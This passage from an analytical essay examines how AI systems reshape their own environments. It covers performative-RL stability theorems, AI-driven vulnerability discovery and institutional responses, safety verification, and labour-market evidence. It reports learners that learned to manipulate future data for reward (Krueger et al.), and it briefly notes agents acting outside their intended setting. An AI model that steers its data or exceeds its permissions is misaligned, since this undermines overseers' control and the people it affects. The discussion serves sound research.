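Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. They assume that when these visit counts change by one unit, the rewards change by at most ε_r and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p. Each round of retraining maximises the total reward minus λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit counts. This penalty, called regularization, discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions. With S states, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

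λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − q)⁴.

The right-hand side divided by λ is analogous to the stability ratio ρ. The required penalty grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the penalty by 16 and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 10,000.

The table applies the condition to an invented environment with five states, four actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a sensitivity of only 0.001 for both rewards and transitions. Retraining picks the feasible visit counts closest to the rewards divided by λ, so the rewards can move those counts by at most √20/λ.

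| Discount factor, q | Effective horizon, equal to the total of the visit counts | λ must exceed | Most that the rewards can move the visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 58 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 36,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 360 million | 0.00000001 |

At a horizon of 10, a penalty large enough for the proof makes the agent almost indifferent to its rewards. It spreads its visits as evenly as the environment permits, whatever the task. The theorem therefore offers little comfort about long-horizon agents unless the environment hardly responds to them. Mandal and colleagues also limit how far the penalised solution can fall short of stability in the original problem, and that limit grows with the sixth power of the horizon. (They remark that the error should grow as the discount factor decreases, but by their own formulas it grows as the factor rises.)

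As with the original theorem, failing the condition doesn't prove that retraining is unstable. In a simulation with q = 0.9, several agents shared control of one figure moving across a grid. One agent retrained repeatedly and the others responded to its policy. With λ at only 1, retraining settled when the others responded smoothly but not when they responded sharply. With a fixed, smooth response, it settled only when λ was large enough.

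*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) found the same fourth power when the environment adjusts gradually to each policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extended the convergence result to a standard model of environments too large to treat state by state.

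The discount factor is a training setting, so it can't be inferred from an agent's ability to finish a 20-hour task. The theorems also don't describe how developers train large language models. But they show why evidence from short tasks may not carry over to long ones. If the horizon grows tenfold and λ stays the same, the maximum sensitivity allowed by the proof falls to one ten-thousandth of its previous value.

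### Why random mixtures no longer suffice

For predictions, Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures removed the need for any limit on sensitivity. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that they don't remove that need for agents that act over several steps. In the counterexample, an agent must pass a series of stages, choosing one of two actions at each. In world A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 sometimes ends the attempt. In world B, the two actions are reversed. The environment always turns into whichever world is worse for the agent's current policy.

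Suppose the unsafe action fails a fifth of the time. An agent that picks at random at every stage does equally badly in both worlds, and even the slightest preference for action 1 brings about world B. A mixture of such nearly random policies can therefore encounter each world half the time.

| Stages | Chance of passing all stages when choosing at random | Average chance when always choosing action 1 |
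|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Choosing action 1 at a single stage gains as much in world A as it loses in world B, so it doesn't help. Choosing it at every stage helps, because success is then certain in A, and its probability in B can't fall below zero. If the agent adopted that policy, the environment would turn into world B, but stability only involves comparing policies in the environments the mixture produced.

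Mandal proves that with two or more stages, every mixture leaves some gap of this kind. Mandal's method can still bring an agent to local stability, where no slight adjustment of its policy would improve its reward. The method requires no assumptions about the environment, so it works even if the environment responds with jumps.

Several agents may also learn in the same environment. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, prove that a stable equilibrium exists in one class of these multi-agent problems, where a single function reflects every agent's gain from changing its policy. Their proof again requires an assumption about sensitivity.

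A stable policy, like a stable predictive model, may be a poor one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a simulation with five states in which the policy of choosing every action equally often is stable. Retraining from that policy never changes it, although another learning method finds a policy with a higher reward.

### Learners that profit from changing their data

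So far the agent has treated each environment as given when it retrained. A learner might also learn to change its data because the new data are easier to predict or bring more reward. It would then be steering as well as learning, in the terms used earlier for search engines. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* how this can happen without anyone intending it.

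In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance from the error in the next. This lowers the total error if the variance is large enough, but only a learner that takes later rounds into account has a reason to do it.

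With ordinary training in small gradient steps, the learners did not try to make later data easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often gave up current accuracy to make later data easier. Each learner's loss covered only the current round, but selection favoured learners that had already changed their data.

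A second test let learners cooperate, which lowered their current reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by one point. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learners should have ignored the later gain. Population-based training again led many of them to cooperate. Even without it, learners using Q-learning, as in the pricing experiments, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. They usually repeated their last action, so they tended to be cooperating again when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived. A developer who sets a short horizon in training may still get an agent that acts as if it had a longer one.

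The same paper describes a simulated news recommender whose choices change both what users like and which users stay. Population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did at low accuracy, and changed them more only when accuracy exceeded 60 per cent. This suggests that a learner must be fairly capable to exploit its influence on users. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

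These were small learners in environments built to include the incentive. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the AI Security Institute's evaluation reports testing Mythos Preview for such an incentive. The case therefore supports the capability argument only by showing what the model can do and how others have responded.

### How institutions responded

The most direct changes are the repairs made to OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux after the model examined them. The total number of repairs is harder to establish from the announcement, because a flaw counts as found before anyone has fixed it. A maintainer still has to confirm the report and write a repair, and users have to install it.

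Maintainers could become the bottleneck. If a volunteer project can handle 20 reports a month and the number it receives rises from 15 to 40, its backlog grows by 20 a month. If a better model raises the number to 80, the backlog grows faster, but the project still repairs only 20 flaws a month. Anthropic evidently expected some strain. It donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, partly to help maintainers respond, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also planned to develop recommendations with security organisations, which might cover how to disclose flaws, sort reports and automate repairs. These plans show what Anthropic thought would have to change, but they aren't evidence that maintainers or software companies have changed their practice.

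JPMorganChase is the only bank named in the launch announcement, and it joined to use the model in its own defence. Anthropic also reported discussions with US officials. In Britain, the AI Security Institute advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access and keep thorough logs. It also concluded that tests without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the most capable models, and planned simulations with active monitoring and incident response. Advice, discussions and planned tests are smaller steps than new rules for banks or software suppliers would be.

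On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that lets qualifying security professionals use its models with fewer blocks on security work. The programme has three tiers, and members of Project Glasswing will move to the one called Specialized Access.

Anthropic also predicted that similar capabilities would soon spread and that attacks could become more frequent and destructive. The repairs and the access programme don't confirm this prediction, because defenders may act before a threat materialises.

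When the flaws Mythos Preview found were repaired, and perhaps whether they were, depended on its output. Some other responses were caused by the announcement instead. Simon Willison, for instance, endorsed the restriction the same day. A company that sped up its updates after reading the announcement would have done so even if Anthropic had overstated the model's abilities.

The effect of Mythos Preview alone is smaller than the difference between today's institutions and those of early 2026, because software companies would have had to respond to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 even without Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Both models then substantially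 exceeded the faster trend, though this may have been a one-time jump.

### A large shift and an unknown sensitivity

These responses are evidence of a deployment shift, but it is less clear how sensitive they are to the exact version of the model. The access programme's sensitivity may be small, because Anthropic's three tiers cover Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and future models. The programme resembles the bank whose phone service attracted new applicants regardless of which credit model it used.

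Repairs depend more on the model version. Suppose a body of software has 1,000 flaws, model A can find 600 of them, and model B can find those and 200 more. If maintainers repair everything a model finds, the deployment shift is 600 repairs for A and 800 for B, but replacing one model with the other changes the total by only 200.

Repaired flaws also stay repaired, so the data on each model depend on which models came before it. If A is released first, B finds only 200 of the remaining 400 flaws, a success rate of 50 per cent instead of the 80 per cent it would have had if released first. If B is released first, A finds nothing. If a company judged each model by the flaws it found in use, the results would reflect the order of release as well as the models' ability.

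Release decisions may be the most sensitive part of the response. Anthropic had made Opus 4.6 generally available but restricted Mythos Preview. If it restricts every model above some capability level, a slight improvement near that level could change who may use the model, much as a borrower's treatment jumps at a credit cutoff. We can't tell from this case whether there is such a sharp threshold, because Anthropic also weighs its safeguards, which may improve gradually.

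### Verification against a model of the world

A developer could try to model how the world responds to an AI system instead of assuming that the response is weak. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mathematical guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

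Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. They also advise assuming that the data will shift, because powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself. In their example, a self-driving car has travelled a million miles safely. Human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, so the old safety record may no longer apply.

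Human behaviour is hard to predict exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under each. The response can then be large, and can even have jumps, as long as the set includes it. But the set is hard to choose. For Mythos Preview, it might have to include what maintainers, attackers, rival developers and regulators could do over several years. The guarantee doesn't cover any response the set leaves out, but if the set includes nearly everything, the verifier may be unable to prove any useful system safe.

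Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step, a system proved safe for ten steps stays safe with probability at least 99 per cent. For 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to 37 per cent. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But carrying out a dangerous plan requires predicting only what matters to its success, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every relevant way things could go wrong.

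Dalrymple led a programme on this approach at ARIA, a British government research agency. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme has since moved away from one planned technical area and towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its core mission is still to build mathematical tools for assurance.

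### Staged access, adaptation and permissions

Staged access is meant to keep each change small enough to observe before the next one. Lee and Zrnic found that retraining is safer when a smaller share of the data responds to the model, which favours a release to a few users. Rank and colleagues found that if the environment depends only weakly on the current policy, keeping each policy in use for several rounds before retraining reduces the penalty needed for convergence.

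The number of users is a poor measure of the responding share in this case. About fifty organisations received Mythos Preview, but Anthropic describes their systems as a very large part of the world's shared exposure to cyberattack. A repair by one of them can reach millions of people who have never used the model. Anthropic wanted this large effect on defence to come before attackers had comparable tools. The announcement reached everyone on the same day, so responses to it did not come in stages. Anthropic can stage only its own releases, so rivals' releases of similar models limit how small it can keep each step.

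Defenders can also adapt by repairing flaws, which removes opportunities for attackers and makes the feedback partly self-negating, as in traffic. This adaptation may reduce the harm a model causes even though it increases the deployment shift. But a growing backlog of repairs would delay the response, and delay can keep self-negating feedback from settling.

Limiting an agent's permissions restricts its influence more directly. The AI Security Institute observed Mythos Preview carrying out attacks after directing it to do so and giving it network access, and a model without that access would have had fewer ways to affect anything. Mandal shows what such a limit can achieve in theory. Suppose that, whatever the policy, the probabilities of where an action leads stay within a total difference of ε_P from fixed reference values. They may jump sharply inside that range. A standard learning method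 then finds a mixture of policies that any single alternative could beat by at most about

q·ε_P/(1 − q)³.

To keep this below 1 per cent of the highest possible total reward, ε_P must be below about 0.0001 when the effective horizon is 10 steps and about 0.000001 when it is 100. The formula may overstate how fast the limit must tighten, but the two-worlds example shows that small differences at each stage can add up to a large one over a long task.

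The bound also assumes that the agent stays within its permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents acted together outside the setting intended for them.

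## Jobs: wide use with small measured effects so far

Only about fifty organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it led to repairs in software that millions of people use. By contrast, a large share of office workers use chatbots at work, but the most detailed records available, from Denmark, show no effect on average pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. This is the strongest evidence against assuming that a widely used system must have a large sensitivity.

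### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly half of American workers use generative AI. Firms report lower use. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that 3.7 per cent of firms in the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey said in September 2023 that they used AI. The Bureau changed its question in November 2025 (*AI and the Two Margins of Work*, 2026), so earlier and later figures are not directly comparable.

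Workers may be ahead of their firms because many start using chatbots on their own. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided a company version or training, 41 per cent of workers had used one at work, but only 7 per cent did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93 per cent had used one and 28 per cent did so daily.

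The adoption share used for traffic counts only people who act on a system's output, and none of these figures measures that. In most surveys, someone who once asked a chatbot for a draft and threw it away counts as a user. The stability ratio in the two-road example was proportional to the adoption share, so counting everyone who has tried a chatbot instead of only daily users would make the ratio about six times as large.

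### Earnings and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard ran their survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, inviting 115,000 workers each time and receiving about 25,000 complete responses. The second round covered 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4 per cent more. But users already earned more before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The study therefore compares how much users' and non-users' earnings have changed since then, a method called difference-in-differences, and finds a difference close to zero. The confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings and on hours, though the month-by-month estimates rule out only changes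 above 3 per cent. According to FlowingData (2025), the first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1 per cent.

The result is the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. No single occupation shows a significant effect, though these estimates are much less precise. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by the same amount as hours elsewhere, again to within 2 per cent.

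Comparing users with non-users can miss an effect that both groups share. If chatbots lowered every accountant's pay by 5 per cent, comparing accountants who use them with those who don't would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also checked the 11 occupations as a whole, and found that their share of all Danish earnings and hours stayed at about 20 per cent. A 5 per cent fall in pay across these occupations would have reduced their share of earnings to about 19.2 per cent, but a 2 per cent fall would have reduced it only to 19.7 per cent, which is easy to overlook. Workers' own reports also suggest little shared effect, since 99.5 per cent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

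Work did change in ways that payroll records don't show. About 85 per cent of users spent some of the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces with chatbot initiatives, roughly one user in six had taken on an entirely new kind of task. Checking AI output for quality and compliance with rules made up 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks. Ten per cent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. So a model that grades essays could receive very different essays even though teachers' pay had not changed.

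Users were also more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's launch. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed workers, but the switchers were too few to affect the average. The chatbot may have helped them switch, or they may have started using it because they were new to the job.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect concerns Americans aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP for firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore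 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

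Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed higher interest rates. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. The same article cites a New York Fed analysis that found firms are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs people can do remotely.

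The table shows how the gap changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for such factors. It compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018.

| Factors controlled for | Difference in employment growth, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
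| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in these data, and remote work explains little. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much more. Controlling for education halves the estimate, but it isn't clear that education is a rival explanation. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so the control may remove part of AI's own effect.

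Timing doesn't settle the question either. Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic and had lost that advantage by late 2022. If this were only a return to normal, the decline would have stopped there, but exposed jobs kept falling further behind other jobs for more than three years.

The gap may be smaller than the payroll data suggest. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey estimate was not statistically different from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where a change in how the survey weights its respondents may partly explain the difference. Young people may also have found similar jobs at firms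 outside the payroll sample.

The Danish study can separate firms that adopted chatbots from those that didn't. Early-career jobs declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption can account for at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in the early-career share of employment. They call this small, although it is nearly a quarter of the fall. Their calculation also leaves out any firms that stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later. Those firms would be responding to AI without adopting it, much as some companies may have responded to the announcement of Mythos Preview without having access to it.

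Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment from June to August 2026, when AI use may first have been wide enough for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent American graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but don't count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu did find some link between unemployment and jobs that allow remote work.

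These results are consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who takes a hospital job instead of becoming a junior programmer lowers employment in an exposed occupation but doesn't add to unemployment. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent.

### From written code to released software

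Research on programming may help explain why heavy use might change final outcomes so little. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

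| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

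People who adopt a tool may be about to start a busy project, and the matching can reduce this bias but not rule it out. Other studies find smaller or negative effects. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which agents made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive.

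Their explanation for the shrinking effect is that people still have to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one human stage and equal weights is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Here A is the amount of code, H is effective human work on it, and Y is finished software. All three equal 1 before AI. If A rises to 2.8, Y rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise Y only to 1.26, because the reviewers can't keep up. But if A stayed at 2.8 and a later tool doubled what the reviewers can do, Y would rise to 2.27. So while review is the bottleneck, final output responds weakly to better code-writing but strongly to anything that relieves that bottleneck.

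The size of the shift also depends on which data a model learns from. AI tools have so far modestly changed the data used to forecast software releases or programmers' pay, but they may have greatly changed the public code that other models learn from, since developers with these tools produce many times as many lines.

### How fast institutions change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument for expecting slow effects. They treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate stages. Methods can advance quickly while the later stages remain slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and organisations demand evidence before they rely on a system. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric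 motor until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers, which took decades. They add that many people who use generative AI use it for only a small part of their working time.

The Danish results fit this account well. Workers use chatbots, check the output and spend the saved time on something else, while pay and staffing stay as they were. Humlum and Vestergaard also mention a possible productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money on training and reorganisation and benefit only later.

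Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already use chatbots for serious work, including medicine, without waiting for their institutions. The Danish survey supports the point about individual use, although far fewer workers use chatbots daily when their employer does nothing to help. Alexander and colleagues also argue that AI could speed up AI research inside a few companies before most of the economy has adapted.

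The comparison with electricity is weakest where AI can take over the steps that slow its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a coding agent may be able to review code, test it and prepare a release. Demirer and colleagues find that autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, and that later agents brought the total increase to 30 per cent. Human work therefore still limits releases, but somewhat less than before. Many bottlenecks outside software, such as licensing rules or a customer's willingness to switch, depend less on the system's capability.

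### Limits on what a null result can bound

The Danish study bounds the average effect of chatbots on the pay and hours of workers in 11 occupations up to the end of 2024. If the checks for effects on non-users are sound, it also bounds that part of the deployment shift. The study shows that wide use alone need not cause a large, quick change in average pay.

The change in average pay is only a lower bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new pay distributions. Suppose all workers earn the same, and then one in twenty loses 30 per cent of their pay while everyone else gains 1.6 per cent. Average pay is almost unchanged, but the average size of a gain or loss is about 3 per cent of original pay, and so is the Wasserstein-1 distance. In Denmark, nearly all workers reported no effect on their earnings, which makes it less likely that large gains and losses are cancelling out.

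Job losses in a small group can also be too small to detect in total employment. In the American payroll data, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. An 11 per cent fall in those occupations would remove about 6 per cent of the age group's jobs. But this age group is less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss would be at most about 0.6 per cent of total employment. A study that could exclude only effects above 2 per cent on all workers would not detect a loss that small.

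These studies also don't measure what happens when one model replaces another. If average pay with either of two chatbots is within 2 per cent of what it would be without them, switching between them can change pay by at most about 4 per cent of that no-chatbot level. That limit applies only to models whose effects researchers have measured. The Danish workers used the chatbots available in 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence about a later model that can do the work where people are now the bottleneck. As with Google's routing trial, the limit doesn't give a value for the sensitivity ε.

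Finally, the effect may be delayed. Suppose a tenth of the remaining adjustment happens each year. After two years, 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, of the final effect would be visible. An effect on pay that will eventually reach 10 per cent would then be only 1.9 per cent, just inside the Danish limit. The table shows the results for other speeds.

| Part of the remaining adjustment made each year | Part of the final effect visible after two years | Largest final effect compatible with a 2 per cent limit |
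|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 44% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 19% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 20.5% |

Many Danish users had also been using a chatbot for less than two years by December 2024. If a tenth of the full adjustment happens each year, then after one year of use the 2 per cent limit would be consistent with a final effect of up to 20 per cent.

However, an argument from delay needs separate evidence about the speed of adjustment, because a null result is consistent with any final effect if the adjustment is slow enough. The American gap for young workers widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, which hints at a delayed response to AI, but a slow decline with another cause would look the same.
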